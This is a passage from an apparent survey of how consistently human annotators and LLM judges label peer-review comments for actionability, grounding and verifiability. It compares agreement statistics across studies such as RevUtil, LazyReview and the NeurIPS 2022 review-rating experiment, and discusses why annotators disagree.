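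Choudhary and colleagues asked a simpler question, whether a sentence calls for action by the authors. Thirty-three crowd workers took part, with five labelling each of the 1,250 sentences. Fleiss' kappa was 0.49, almost the same as the 0.48 in a pilot with 50 other sentences. All five workers agreed on nearly half of the sentences, four agreed on about 30%, and three agreed on the remaining 20% or so. Any two workers labelling the same sentence therefore agreed about 76% of the time. This and the kappa imply that roughly six in ten labels fell in the larger category, so the imbalance between categories lowered the kappa only slightly. Workers labelling at random with those frequencies would have been unanimous on only about 10% of the sentences. Choudhary and colleagues treat the majority label as correct, although one changed vote could have reversed it where workers split three to two.

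The gap between the crowd workers' 0.49 and RevUtil's 0.614 does not show that people with doctoral training agree better than crowd workers. RevUtil's quadratic-weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, which are impossible with yes/no labels. The crowd workers also had less context because they judged single sentences.

In *Peer Reviewing Revisited*, Bucur, Kuhn and Ceolin (2019) proposed Linkflows, a set of labels that reviewers would attach to their own comments as they wrote them. To test the labels, the three researchers independently annotated 450 comments from open reviews in computer science journals and workshops. Their Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.42 but varied widely across the four types of label. It was 0.68 for whether a comment concerns syntax, style or content, and 0.62 for whether it is positive, neutral or negative. It was 0.37 for whether the authors must act, may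 act or need not act, which is the type closest to actionability. Kappa was 0.03 for the comment's impact on the paper's quality, scored from 1 to 5.

Bucur and colleagues suggest that agreement on impact was low because they had not defined the five levels. Their use of Fleiss' kappa also contributed, since it ignores the order of the scores and most impact scores were 2, 3 or 4. The same problem affects the kappa for required action, but less. The three answers were about equally common, so a kappa of 0.37 means that two annotators gave the same answer about 58% of the time. Some of their disagreements were between "must" and "may", which matter less to an author than those between "must" and "need not".

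Eleven of the original reviewers also classified one comment each from their own reviews, and 79 peers, mostly academics, labelled the same eleven comments. Bucur and colleagues compared the average answers of each group on a measure where 0 is perfect agreement and random answers would score 0.67. On required action, the reviewers' answers differed from the researchers' by 0.26 and from the peers' by 0.29, while the researchers' and peers' answers differed by only 0.17. Bucur and colleagues conclude that some of what a reviewer meant is lost when other people label the comment afterwards. The evidence for this is thin, because there were only eleven comments and each had a single answer from its reviewer. A single answer tends to lie further from a group average than another group average does, even when everyone understands the comment in the same way.

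### Comparisons of whole reviews

Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, built an AI reviewer that keeps a log of evidence as it reads a paper. To compare it with other systems, they recruited five people who had reviewed for leading AI conferences. The evaluators saw two anonymous machine-written reviews of the same paper, along with its title, its abstract and a link to the full text. They chose the better review or declared a tie on each of four qualities. The guidelines described the qualities with five-point scales based on RevUtil's, but the evaluators gave no scores.

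Each evaluator judged 150 pairs of reviews from 30 papers. All five evaluators shared about a fifth of those papers, so agreement in the main round was measured on about six papers and 30 pairs of reviews. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 for grounding, 0.56 for technical depth, 0.55 for verifiability and 0.44 for actionability. In RevUtil, agreement was higher for actionability than for grounding.

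Fang and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa and the average quadratic-weighted kappa for pairs of evaluators. Grounding leads actionability by 0.68 to 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, but only by 0.50 to 0.46 on quadratic-weighted kappa. Verifiability has the highest quadratic-weighted kappa of the four qualities (0.66) and the lowest Fleiss' kappa (0.43). Such large changes in rank suggest that the sample is too small to rank the qualities with much confidence. Fang and colleagues give no intervals, but a standard approximation for 30 independent pairs gives a margin of error of about ±0.18 for actionability's alpha and ±0.13 for grounding's. The real margins are wider because several pairs come from the same paper.

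### Finding what a comment refers to

Researchers can have several people look for the target of a review comment and check whether they find the same one, instead of asking annotators whether authors could tell what the comment refers to. Ou, Walden and colleagues (2025) did this in *CLAIMCHECK* with reviews of rejected NeurIPS submissions. They annotated the reviews themselves, with access to the full papers, and all were doctoral students or full-time AI researchers. They marked passages in which a reviewer disputes one of the paper's claims, then picked the disputed claims from a list that GPT-4o had extracted, adding any that were missing.

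Only one person annotated each review in the main dataset, so Ou and colleagues measured agreement in a pilot with five reviews. The average F1 between annotators was 0.285 for the choice of disputed claims. If each annotator had picked one claim per weakness, they would have picked the same one less than 30% of the time. Giving partial credit for similarly worded claims raises the average to 0.458. A claim is much smaller than a section or a table, so two annotators who chose different claims might still have directed the authors to the same page. Still, experts who had the paper in front of them often disagreed about exactly what a reviewer was disputing.

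The pilot annotators also scored, from 1 to 5, how well founded and how subjective each weakness is. The two alphas were 0.13 and 0.18, but Ou and colleagues match them to the two scores differently in their table and their text. Both alphas are very low. They are also imprecise, because reviews in the main dataset contain 2.8 such weaknesses on average, and at that rate five reviews would contain only about 14.

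*Metag* (2026) reports a larger test of a related task, matching action items from peer review to changes in the revised manuscript. Two of eleven annotators labelled each of 575 items. On average, the sets of changes they chose overlapped by half. They agreed on whether there was any matching change for about 80% of the items, with a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.369. When one annotator found no matching change, the other also found none in about 51% of cases, compared with about 20% overall. Some of this disagreement may arise because authors can meet a clear request in ways that are hard to trace.

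| Study | Unit | Annotators | Label and scale | Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadallah and colleagues | 1,430 comments, no paper | Two selected recruits and the lead author | Actionability, 1–5 | Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.614 |
| | | | Grounding and specificity, 1–5 | Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.435 |
| | | | Verifiability, 1–5 | Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.495 |
| | | | Helpfulness, 1–5 | Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.511 |
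| Choudhary and colleagues | 1,250 sentences | Five crowd workers each | Actionable, yes/no | Fleiss' kappa | 0.49 |
| Bucur and colleagues | 450 comments | The three designers of the labels | Action required, suggested or not needed | Fleiss' kappa | 0.37 |
| | | | Impact, 1–5 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.03 |
| Fang and colleagues | About 30 pairs of whole reviews, paper available | Five conference reviewers | More actionable review, or tie | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.44 |
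| | | | Better grounded review, or tie | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.70 |
| Ou and colleagues | Weaknesses in five reviews, paper available | Five of the study's authors | Well-foundedness and subjectivity, 1–5 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.13 and 0.18 |
| *Metag* | 575 action items | Two of eleven annotators each | Any matching change, yes/no | Cohen's kappa | 0.369 |

In several of these studies, annotators agree better on what a comment is about than on how good it is. This is clearest in Bucur and colleagues' study, where they agreed better on a comment's topic than on its impact. In Ou and colleagues' pilot, alpha was 0.78 for whether a weakness concerns novelty and 0.52 for whether it concerns related work, both far above the values for whether it is well founded. Kappa for correctness was also low in Kim and colleagues' study, though partly because the labels were skewed.

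The pattern has exceptions. Alpha was 0.0 for whether a weakness concerns clarity, partly because reviewers write that something "is unclear" when they doubt its novelty. Five annotators who classified the kind of evaluative act in 470 comments for *ReviewMap* (2026) reached a mean pairwise kappa of only 0.555. Agreement on actionability is moderate, perhaps because an annotator can often see in the text that a reviewer is asking for something but has to guess whether the authors would know how to do it.

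### Why the order of grounding and actionability reverses

RevUtil and the ProReviewer evaluation both report alpha and quadratic-weighted kappa. In RevUtil, annotators agree less on grounding than on actionability, by 0.17 on alpha (0.391 against 0.561) and 0.18 on kappa. In the ProReviewer evaluation, they agree more on grounding, by 0.26 on alpha and 0.04 on kappa. The RevUtil result is based on 1,430 comments and holds for every pair of annotators. The ProReviewer result is much less certain, and some of the difference may be due to chance.

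One possible cause is the change from scores to comparisons, because annotators who differ only in strictness would still choose the same review as the better grounded of two. In RevUtil, however, the annotators disagree about which comments are better grounded, and comparisons would not have removed that disagreement. If strictness were the main reason for the low kappa on grounding, Spearman's correlation, which ignores differences in strictness, would be well above the kappa of 0.435, but it is 0.418. For actionability, Spearman's correlation is 0.598, also slightly below kappa.

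Skewed scores may better explain why RevUtil's kappa is lowest for grounding and specificity. Only 13% of comments received three different scores on this label, the smallest share for any label, and most of the scores were high. Low kappa with so few three-way splits is typical of skewed labels.

A rough calculation suggests that skewed scores alone could explain why kappa is lower for grounding and specificity (0.435) than for actionability (0.614). Across the 15 combinations of venue and year in RevUtil, the mean score is about 4.36 for grounding and specificity and 3.97 for actionability, excluding comments without a majority. On a scale from 1 to 5 with mean m, the variance can be at most (5 − m)(m − 1), which is about 2.1 for grounding and 3.1 for actionability. If the actual variances have the same ratio, about 0.70, and the annotators' errors are equally large on both labels, a kappa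 of 0.614 for actionability would correspond to about 0.45 for grounding. Both assumptions could be wrong, but anyone could test the second on the public dataset by comparing the average squared difference between annotators' scores on the two labels.

In the ProReviewer evaluation, the reviews seem to differ more in grounding than in actionability, which would make grounding easier to agree on. Fang and colleagues estimated from the human comparisons that the strongest system would beat the weakest about 95% of the time on grounding and 78% on actionability. This evidence is partly circular, because random errors by the evaluators on actionability would also make the systems look more alike. Scores from three judge models, which don't depend on the human choices, also varied more for grounding. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average scores of the systems and model sizes tested ranged from 0.12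 to 0.66 for grounding and from 0.13 to 0.46 for actionability.

Access to the paper could also help annotators more with grounding than with actionability. A complaint about "the ablation" may seem vague on its own but have an obvious target in a paper with only one ablation study. In Bucur and colleagues' study, peers said more context was needed in only 2.6% of their answers about required action, so not having the paper may matter little for judging actionability. The benefit for grounding may be limited too, since annotators in Ou and colleagues' pilot had the papers and still often chose different claims.

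Sadallah and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full paper for 100 comments to test the effect of context. Its scores then matched the human scores less well on every label except verifiability. But the human annotators had scored the comments without seeing the papers, so this result cannot show whether seeing them would have improved agreement among annotators.

The definition of grounding changed as well. RevUtil's guidelines accept implicit references to a part of the paper, and Sadallah and colleagues trace many disputes to such references. In the ProReviewer evaluation, evaluators judge whether a review refers to specific sections, tables, figures or equations, and the guidelines describe a score of 3 as having "no structural reference". Evaluators can check for these without guessing what authors would understand, but for actionability they must still judge whether an action is explicit or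 implicit and concrete or vague. The new wording should therefore raise agreement on grounding in particular.

The published figures are evidence against an explanation based on differences in annotators' strictness, and are consistent with one based on how much the comments or reviews differ. They can't separate the second explanation from the effects of access to the paper or the new definition, because Fang and colleagues changed all of these at once, along with the unit of annotation. Researchers could isolate the effect of the comparison format without new annotation by pairing RevUtil comments and checking how often annotators scored the same comment higher. To isolate the effect of access to the paper, they would need similar annotators to score the same comments with and without it.

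### Whether RevUtil's figures are an upper estimate

RevUtil's figures probably overstate how much two ordinary reviewers would agree if given the same guidelines and comments, because the selection favoured recruits who interpreted the scales as their designers do. Sadallah and colleagues publish no agreement figures for the 46 people they did not choose, so no one can calculate the size of the effect.

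One annotator, Z, is in both of the pairs that agree best on actionability, verifiability and helpfulness. Sadallah and colleagues do not say who Z is. If Z is the lead author, who designed the scales, then the two recruits agree less with each other than with the designer. In that case, the recruits' kappas of 0.543 for actionability and 0.438 for grounding and specificity are a better guide to agreement between other users, although the recruits are themselves a selected pair.

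RevUtil's figures still hold for the three annotators who produced them, despite how they were selected. Candidates who matched the reference labels by luck would not have kept agreeing over 1,430 further comments, so the high agreement on actionability must come from a shared reading of the scale. A team that trains its annotators to a similar standard could expect similar results on similar comments.

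Annotators might agree more closely than these figures show if they had access to the papers, a stricter definition of grounding or a more varied set of comments. More careful recruitment alone seems unlikely to raise agreement on grounding much, since no pair in RevUtil exceeded 0.47 on that label even after Sadallah and colleagues had chosen the best two of 48 candidates.

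## Why annotators give the same comment different scores

Annotators often disagree because a review comment leaves something out, such as the passage it refers to or the change the reviewer wants, and each annotator fills the gap differently. Other disagreements come from gaps in the scoring guidelines or lapses in attention. Sadallah and colleagues looked for causes in 40 RevUtil comments, ten for each label, that all three annotators had scored differently. They also examined all 187 comments with three different scores for grounding and specificity. RevUtil's human scores come without written reasons, so any explanation of an annotator's score is an inference from the comment and the guidelines.

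### References the authors have to work out

For grounding and specificity, Sadallah and colleagues blame most of the splits on implicit references. Their example is "The method is only tested on two datasets." An annotator could defend four of the five scores:

| Score | Where is the problem? | What is the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Uncertain: the reviewer may mean the experiments or a broad claim in the abstract | Unclear: the reviewer doesn't say what kind of data is missing |
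| 3 | Uncertain, for the same reason | Clear: two datasets are too few |
| 4 | Clear: a paper usually lists its datasets in one place | Unclear: the reviewer doesn't say what kind of data is missing |
| 5 | Clear: a paper usually lists its datasets in one place | Clear: two datasets are too few |

Only a 1 is hard to defend, since the comment does point to the testing of the method. Under the guidelines, a general remark is fully grounded if it is clear which sections the reviewer means, which supports a 4 or a 5. But the guidelines' example of a 2, a complaint that the improvement is marginal on many of the datasets, is about as easy to trace to the experiments. A comment that refers to outside work should also give concrete examples, according to the guidelines, so an annotator who reads "only two" as a comparison with other papers may expect the reviewer to name the missing datasets.

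Sadallah and colleagues compared the scores of the 187 comments in pairs, three pairs per comment. They conclude that a general trend of agreement persists even among these comments, because most of the paired scores are only one or two points apart. However, most would be that close by chance, since five possible scores form ten pairs of different scores, and seven of those pairs are one or two points apart.

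| Difference between two scores | Share in RevUtil | Share if three different scores are drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 40.3% | 40% |
| 2 points | 36% | 30% |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 20% |
| 4 points | 6.2% | 10% |

The average difference is 1.9 points, compared with 2.0 for random scores, so the trend is slight but probably real. The percentages can only come from 64 comments with three consecutive scores, 88 whose highest and lowest scores are three points apart, and 35 that received both a 1 and a 5. Random scores would give about 56, 75 and 56. In a chi-squared test, the probability of a gap this large is about 0.3%, though the test assumes that all five scores were equally likely, which they were not. Annotators gave the same comment both a 1 and a 5 somewhat less often than expected by chance, but otherwise their scores varied almost as widely as random ones.

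In 25 of the 35 widest splits, the third score was a 3. For each of these comments, one annotator thought the authors could not find the passage it referred to, another thought they could guess, and the third thought they would know exactly where to look. These comments make up less than 2% of the dataset. But the 187 comments exclude any that two annotators scored 5 and the third scored 1, so they are not a full count of serious disagreements.

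### How much detail an action needs

For actionability, Sadallah and colleagues give the example "The architecture used for the experiments is not clearly explained." Two annotators scored it high and the third scored it low. All three scores differed, so the high ones were presumably a 4 and a 5. An annotator could give a 5 by reading the complaint as a plain request to explain the architecture, or a 4 by deciding that the authors have to infer the request but then know what to do. An annotator could also give a 2, because the reviewer doesn't say which details are missing, such as the number of layers, their sizes or the connections between them.

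The level of detail a comment needs is unsettled even in Sadallah and colleagues' own material. In one RevUtil comment, a reviewer criticizes the construction of an Arabic dataset and says that "more information on the translation and filtering methodology is needed". Its human score is 3, for an action that is explicit but vague. Another reviewer asks the authors to "add some details on how to solve the optimization in the main paper". A language model labelled this request explicit and concrete, which makes it a 5, and the person who checked the model's explanation gave it full marks for correctness. Both reviewers ask for more about a topic without saying which details would be enough.

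When two annotators disagree only over concreteness, their actionability scores differ by two points (2 against 4, or 3 against 5), compared with one point when they disagree only over explicitness. Quadratic-weighted kappa squares these differences, so it penalises the dispute over concreteness four times as much. If the two disputes were equally common and unrelated, concreteness would account for four fifths of the total penalty.

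A comment on an image-recognition method illustrates the dispute with the smaller penalty. The reviewer notes that competing methods have results for larger networks and writes, "It would be interesting to see" the same for the new method. The human score is 5. An annotator who read the sentence as a polite wish, and so an implicit request, would have given it a 4, for a penalty of 1. An annotator who considered the request about the Arabic dataset concrete would have given that comment a 5 instead of a 3, for a penalty of 4.

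Each score from 2 to 5 stands for one combination of two judgements, explicitness and concreteness. If the annotators followed the scale, anyone with their individual scores could convert them back into the two judgements and measure agreement on each separately.

The rules for verifiability leave even more room for disagreement. Sadallah and colleagues found that annotators often disagreed on borderline cases, which one treated as a fact and another as a claim. The guidelines count "Important methods like X are not discussed" as a claim because it implies that the authors should discuss X. But under the same guidelines, a statement that only notes that something is missing, without suggesting a change, contains no claim. The example fits either rule, depending on whether the annotator reads a suggestion into it.

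### Missing context and different knowledge

None of the three RevUtil annotators had the paper, so its absence can explain their disagreement only if they imagined the paper differently. One reviewer was confused about the test results on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and asked, "are the labels to these sets not available to the public?" The authors would know what the reviewer meant if the paper had a single table of GLUE test results, but they might not if it discussed GLUE in five places. A model gave this comment a 1 for grounding because the comment names no part of the paper, and the human checker rated that explanation 2 out of 5 for correctness.

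*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two reasons why a labelling task may have no single correct answer. A task is ambiguous if it gives too little context to tell what the speaker means, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept. The GLUE question is a case of ambiguity, and giving annotators the paper under review might resolve it. The dispute over the Arabic dataset is a case of vagueness, since annotators could not learn from the paper how much detail makes a request concrete. In preliminary work, Sadallah and colleagues found that annotators seldom needed the rest of the review to understand a comment, but acknowledge that some comments may be more useful when read with the passages they refer to.

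Annotators also differ in what they know about the field. One reviewer asks for an analysis of the solutions an algorithm reaches, "e.g. the approximation ratio", which is a guarantee of how close a solution comes to the best possible one. The human score for actionability is 5. An annotator unfamiliar with the term may not know how the authors would carry out the request. A specialist would understand it but might know that proving such a guarantee can take months. The specialist could reasonably call the request vague because the reviewer suggests no way to do it. RevUtil's recruits all came from computing, but its comments cover language processing, image recognition and optimisation theory, and few people know all of these well.

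Scoring verifiability requires knowledge of the field, because the guidelines let a reviewer support a claim by appealing to common knowledge in that field. In their example of a comment that scores 5, the reviewer calls a result surprising because such results usually need strong assumptions about the network's architecture. Annotators who don't know whether that is true have to take the reviewer's word for it or lower the score. Sadallah and colleagues concede that the labels depend heavily on the annotator's skill and experience. They don't report whether agreement was higher on topics that the annotators knew, so the size of the effect is unknown.

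### Agreement at the ends of the scale

When at least two of RevUtil's annotators agreed on a score, it was usually a 5 or a 1. Sadallah and colleagues infer that annotators agree more easily on extreme cases than on intermediate ones, which is plausible. A comment that points to Figure 8 and asks about focusing distances missing from the training data leaves little doubt about its target, and its human score for grounding and specificity is 5. The comment on the Arabic dataset, which scored 3 on every label, has a recognisable topic but doesn't state which part of the paper it refers to, so an annotator could easily score it higher or lower.

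The distribution of agreed scores is weak evidence for this, however, because common scores get a majority more often even when annotators score at random. If three annotators each give a 5 half the time and a 3 a tenth of the time at random, at least two of them will give a 5 to 50% of the comments and a 3 to only 2.8%. The 5 is five times as common as the 3 but gets a majority about 18 times as often. A fairer test would take the comments that one annotator scored 3 and check how much more often than usual the others also gave a 3, then do the same for the 5s.

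### Error or real differences between readers

Most work on review comments treats disagreement between annotators as error. On this view, each comment has a true score, and annotators miss it because they are careless, misread the guidelines, or are habitually strict or lenient. Researchers try to recover the true score with an average or a majority vote, or drop the comments that annotators score differently.

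In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues that much disagreement in language tasks is plausible variation between annotators who are doing their best. She calls this human label variation and keeps the word "error" for differences caused by such things as lapses of attention. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two views can't both hold. Perspectivism, a related movement, treats labels as the perceptions of different people and keeps them separate. If three annotators give a comment 5, 4 and 2, no score has a majority, and the average is 3.7, which none of them gave. Plank would keep all three scores, and a model could learn to predict their distribution.

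Plank supports this with results from other tasks. She reports that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) found plausible variation in at least 20% of their data when people judged whether one sentence follows from another. She also cites evidence that models trained only on items with high agreement can perform worse. But she acknowledges that learning directly from individual labels has so far worked better for images than for language, and that evidence for language is scarce. She calls separating errors from informative variation an open and largely overlooked problem.

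RevUtil's annotators predict whether a paper's authors could find the passage a comment refers to or carry out its request. When annotators judge whether a remark is offensive, by contrast, their own reactions are part of what researchers want to know. A split between RevUtil's annotators is informative if authors would split in the same way, for example because a doctoral student needs more detail than an experienced researcher. If every author would find the passage at once, the annotators who gave a low score were wrong, even if they were sincere.

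Ou and colleagues come closer to Plank's view. The annotators in their pilot agreed poorly on how well founded and how subjective reviewers' objections were. Some also disagreed about whether a reviewer was objecting that a claim lacked evidence or that evidence contradicted it. Ou and colleagues regard this disagreement as typical of real reviewers, which is plausible, but the pilot was too small to settle it.

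### When several scores are reasonable

Both views usually assume that each annotator has one score in mind. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study cases where a rubric allows several valid interpretations, so one person may consider more than one score correct. They call this rating indeterminacy. The comment about two datasets is an example, since a single annotator could find both a 3 and a 5 reasonable.

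In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, Guerdan and colleagues describe how a recorded score comes about:

o = F(Eθ)

Here θ describes the sets of scores that annotators would consistently accept if they worked carefully, and the share of annotators who would accept each set. E adds mistakes, such as overlooking a reasonable score. F describes how annotators choose when the form allows only one score, and o is the resulting distribution of recorded scores.

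Annotators who would accept either of two scores can produce the same data as annotators who disagree. Suppose half of one group firmly believe that the comment about two datasets deserves a 3 and the other half that it deserves a 5, while everyone in a second group accepts both scores and tosses a coin. Both groups will record about as many 3s as 5s. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even when annotators make no mistakes, we can't work out from single choices which sets of scores they would accept unless there is an option for every combination they might accept. A yes/no question meets this condition if it has a third option for people who find both answers reasonable. RevUtil's annotators had to choose one score on each scale, so we can't tell from their labels how often they would have accepted another.

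This also affects how researchers choose judge models. In 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges chosen by their agreement with single human scores could be up to 31% worse than judges chosen using the sets of scores that people accept. None of the material suggests that the gap would be the same size for review comments.

The three accounts make different predictions about what happens when annotators score a comment again, receive clearer guidelines or talk to each other.

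| | Error around a true score | Readers who differ | Several reasonable scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same annotator scores the comment again | The two scores differ about as much as two annotators' scores, apart from differences in strictness | The annotator mostly repeats the first score | The score may change, but only to another that the annotator accepts |
| Clearer guidelines | Fewer people misread the scale, and scores move towards the true one | Scores converge only where the guidelines impose one reading | Scores converge because fewer of them remain reasonable |
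| Discussion | Separate groups reach the same score | Groups may reach different scores or none | Groups agree easily but may choose different scores |

Repeat scoring is the most informative of these tests. If an annotator scores the same comments twice, far enough apart to have forgotten the first scores, the average squared difference between the two sets measures how much that person's scores vary between occasions. The average squared difference between two annotators includes this variation and any stable differences between them. If the average were 0.5 for repeat scores and 2 between annotators, stable differences would account for three quarters of the disagreement. Sadallah and colleagues report no repeat scores.

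Even this test wouldn't separate mistakes from legitimate differences. The RevUtil annotator whose no-claim labels differed from the others' might repeat nearly all of them a month later, and researchers would still have to decide whether the labels come from a misunderstanding or from a fair reading of conflicting rules. Conversely, an annotator who considers both a 3 and a 5 acceptable for a comment might change scores without making a mistake either time.

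### What clearer guidelines and discussion achieve

The best evidence on clearer guidelines comes from *LazyReview* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which two doctoral students with reviewing experience labelled segments of reviews for "lazy thinking". This term covers the poor reviewing habits that ACL Rolling Review's guidelines warn against, such as dismissing results as unsurprising or not novel. The students saw the whole review but not the paper, and chose a category for each segment. They could also answer "None", or "Not Enough Information" if a segment was not specific enough or they needed the paper to classify it.

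In the first round, the students labelled 50 segments using ACL Rolling Review's existing guidelines. For the second, Purkayastha and colleagues added fuller descriptions, clearer category names and two extra categories from an older conference guide, and the students labelled the same 50 segments again. For the third, they added an example for each category and switched to 50 new segments. A new group of doctoral students, who had not helped write the guidelines, later labelled the same segments under the same instructions.

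| Round | Guidelines | Segments | Cohen's kappa, original annotators | Cohen's kappa, fresh annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Existing | First 50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 2 | Fuller descriptions and names | The same 50 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 3 | Worked examples added | 50 new | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The students' confidence rose along with their agreement. In the first round it was mostly low, which suggests that they knew they were guessing between categories and were not just careless. They agreed well on which segments were unproblematic but struggled to name the problem in the rest. In a separate check, three annotators decided only whether each of 100 segments was a candidate for lazy thinking, and their kappa was 0.82. The categories overlap. For example, one reviewer calls an approach "rather incremental" and the paper not "an eye-opener". Purkayastha and colleagues classify this as a complaint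 that the results are not novel, but an annotator could also read it as a complaint that they are not surprising.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. With 50 segments, each kappa has a margin of error of about ±0.16 if chance agreement is 15%, so the increase from 0.31 to 0.38 could easily be noise. The annotators had also seen those segments before and may have become more consistent through practice. The larger increase, to 0.52, came when the segments changed, and the new ones may have been easier to classify. The fresh annotators' results show that the gain doesn't depend on helping to write the guidelines, but they don't rule out the possibility that the new segments were easier, because both groups labelled the same ones. A better-controlled experiment would give two groups the same new segments and show the worked examples to only one group.

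If the gain is real, it fits all three accounts in the table, since worked examples could correct misreadings, impose one of several readings or make some categories unreasonable. They could also raise agreement by teaching annotators a shortcut. Purkayastha and colleagues used the shortest segments as examples because annotators preferred them, and someone who learns from short examples may start to match words such as "novel" without considering the rest of the comment. Unless the new segments explain the whole improvement, the results rule out the idea that annotators' backgrounds or tastes fixed their disagreement from the start.

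Simulations in the earlier version of Guerdan and colleagues' paper suggest that tighter instructions may be worth the effort. For choosing a judge model, one human score per item on a task with an option for every answer worked as well as three scores per item on a task that lacked some options. The full set of options included accepting several answers, so the result supports recording uncertainty as well as writing stricter rules.

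There is much less evidence on discussion between annotators. Sadallah and the paper's second author independently scored the reference comments used to select annotators, then discussed their differences until they agreed. They don't report how often they had disagreed, how often one of them had overlooked something, or how often one simply gave way. They had also written the scales together, so their agreement is weak evidence that other readers would agree after talking. In *LazyReview*, a senior researcher settled the students' disagreements, which produced a single label but didn't show whether either student was wrong. A better test would be to have several pairs of annotators discuss the same disputed comments separately, then compare the scores they settle on.

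## Authors as judges of the comments they receive

The definitions of grounding and actionability both refer to a paper's authors, who have to find the passage and make the change. But RevUtil's annotators were outsiders who had to guess what the authors would understand. The authors know whether the paper has one ablation study or three, and whether they have the data and computing time for a new experiment. They also do the work, so a low score is supposed to mean that they would be confused. Even authors do not find every comment clear, though. In interviews for *ReviseMate* (2025), a study of tools for digesting reviews, most participants, including experienced authors, stressed the importance of matching comments to the relevant paragraphs.

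Authors also have a stake in the decision. They may resent precise instructions from a reviewer who recommends rejection, and if researchers ask for ratings after the decision, authors already know the outcome. Their knowledge of the paper is a separate problem because it lets them fill in what a comment omits. Authors who know they forgot to report the learning rate may read "more training details" as a request for the learning rate.

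Authors can fill in what a comment leaves out, and whether this makes them worse judges depends on the label. If they find the right passage from a slight hint, the comment was grounded, at least for them. But a comment is actionable only if it tells them what to do, so an action they worked out on their own doesn't count.

### Ratings of whole reviews at NeurIPS 2022

The largest test of authors as judges used whole reviews. For *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) recruited 7,740 volunteers at NeurIPS 2022. These were 3,429 authors, who rated the reviews of their own papers; 2,395 reviewers, who rated other reviews of papers they had reviewed; 493 meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviewing of several papers; and 1,423 external reviewers, who knew the field but had not handled the paper. The volunteers completed 24,638 evaluations of 9,870 reviews.

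Evaluators gave each review an overall score from 1 to 7. They also used five-point scales to rate the reviewer's understanding of the paper and the review's coverage, support for its evaluations, and constructiveness. The constructiveness item is the closest to actionability because it covers whether critical comments come with "actionable items on how to improve the paper", but it also covers whether the review is unbiased and polite.

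To measure disagreement, Goldberg and colleagues took pairs of evaluators who had rated the same two reviews and checked whether both scored the same review higher. They dropped ties, which made up 29% of the comparisons for the overall score and 37% to 40% for the criteria. In the remaining comparisons, evaluators disagreed 28% to 32% of the time, while random scores would give 50%. The measure ignores differences in strictness, so they do not explain the disagreement. The calculation pools all four groups, so it does not show how often authors disagreed with outsiders.

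Authors preferred favourable reviews. Goldberg and colleagues found 418 pairs of reviews in which one recommended accepting a paper, the other recommended rejecting it, and the same author had rated both. The longer review in each pair was at most one and a half times the length of the shorter. At least two non-authors had also rated each review, and their average scores for the two were within a point. The paper's authors still scored the favourable review 1.41 points higher on average.

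| Score | Favourable minus unfavourable review, rated by authors | Padded minus original review, rated by external evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Overall (7 points) | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Understanding (5 points) | 1.12 | 0.25 |
| Coverage (5 points) | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Substantiation (5 points) | 1.28 | 0.31 |
| Constructiveness (5 points) | 1.15 | 0.37 |

Goldberg and colleagues call this a bias. The authors may sometimes be right, because a reviewer who misreads a paper is probably more likely to reject it, and the authors are best placed to notice. But a misreading should mainly lower the scores for understanding and substantiation, and the gap for constructiveness is about as large, which looks more like a general reaction to the verdict. If so, researchers could reduce the problem by asking authors to compare comments from the same review, which all share one verdict. An average over many reviews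 would still mix actionability with favourability.

Authors also seem to vary more in strictness than other evaluators do. Goldberg and colleagues fitted a model that divides the overall scores into quality, leniency and leftover error. With the variance of quality set to 1, the variance of leniency is 0.78 for authors and 0.43 to 0.46 for the other groups. The leftover variance, which the model assumes is the same for every group, is 1.47. A single author's score therefore has a reliability of 1 / (1 + 0.78 + 1.47), or about 0.31, compared with about 0.34 for anyone else. The difference is small because most of the error is leftover. Some of the apparent variation in authors' strictness may be another effect of the verdict. Each author rated reviews of at most two papers, all their own, so an author whose reviewers all recommended rejection would look like a harsh judge.

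The last column of the table comes from a randomised experiment with needlessly long reviews. Goldberg and colleagues chose one review of each of ten papers and padded it, for example by repeating the summary or copying in the paper's abstract. This raised the average length from 268 to 755 words without adding any criticism or advice. They then showed each of 458 external evaluators either the original or the padded version of one review. The average overall score was 3.73 for the originals and 4.29 for the padded versions, and even the constructiveness score rose.

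No authors took part in this experiment, because they had already seen the real reviews. Authors might be less forgiving of padding, since they have to read and answer it, but Goldberg and colleagues' data can't show whether they are. The padding nearly tripled the reviews' length, so a few extra words in a single comment may have much less effect.

### Ratings of single comments

*MARG* (D'Arcy, Hope and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings of individual comments, all written by systems based on GPT-4. Nine researchers in language technology and human-computer interaction uploaded papers and rated comments from three systems without knowing which system had written each one. The study asked participants whether they had written the papers they uploaded, but the main results do not separate authors from other readers. No verdict depended on the comments, which removes one objection to asking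 authors.

Participants rated 71% of the comments from the most elaborate system as specific or very specific. The system wrote about 17 comments per paper, of which participants rated only 3.7 as good. Among accurate comments, they rated 57% of the specific ones as good, compared with 19% of the generic ones. But even among comments they considered fully accurate and very specific, they did not rate 41% as good. The systems are old and the group was small, so the exact percentages matter less than the finding that specific comments are not always useful.

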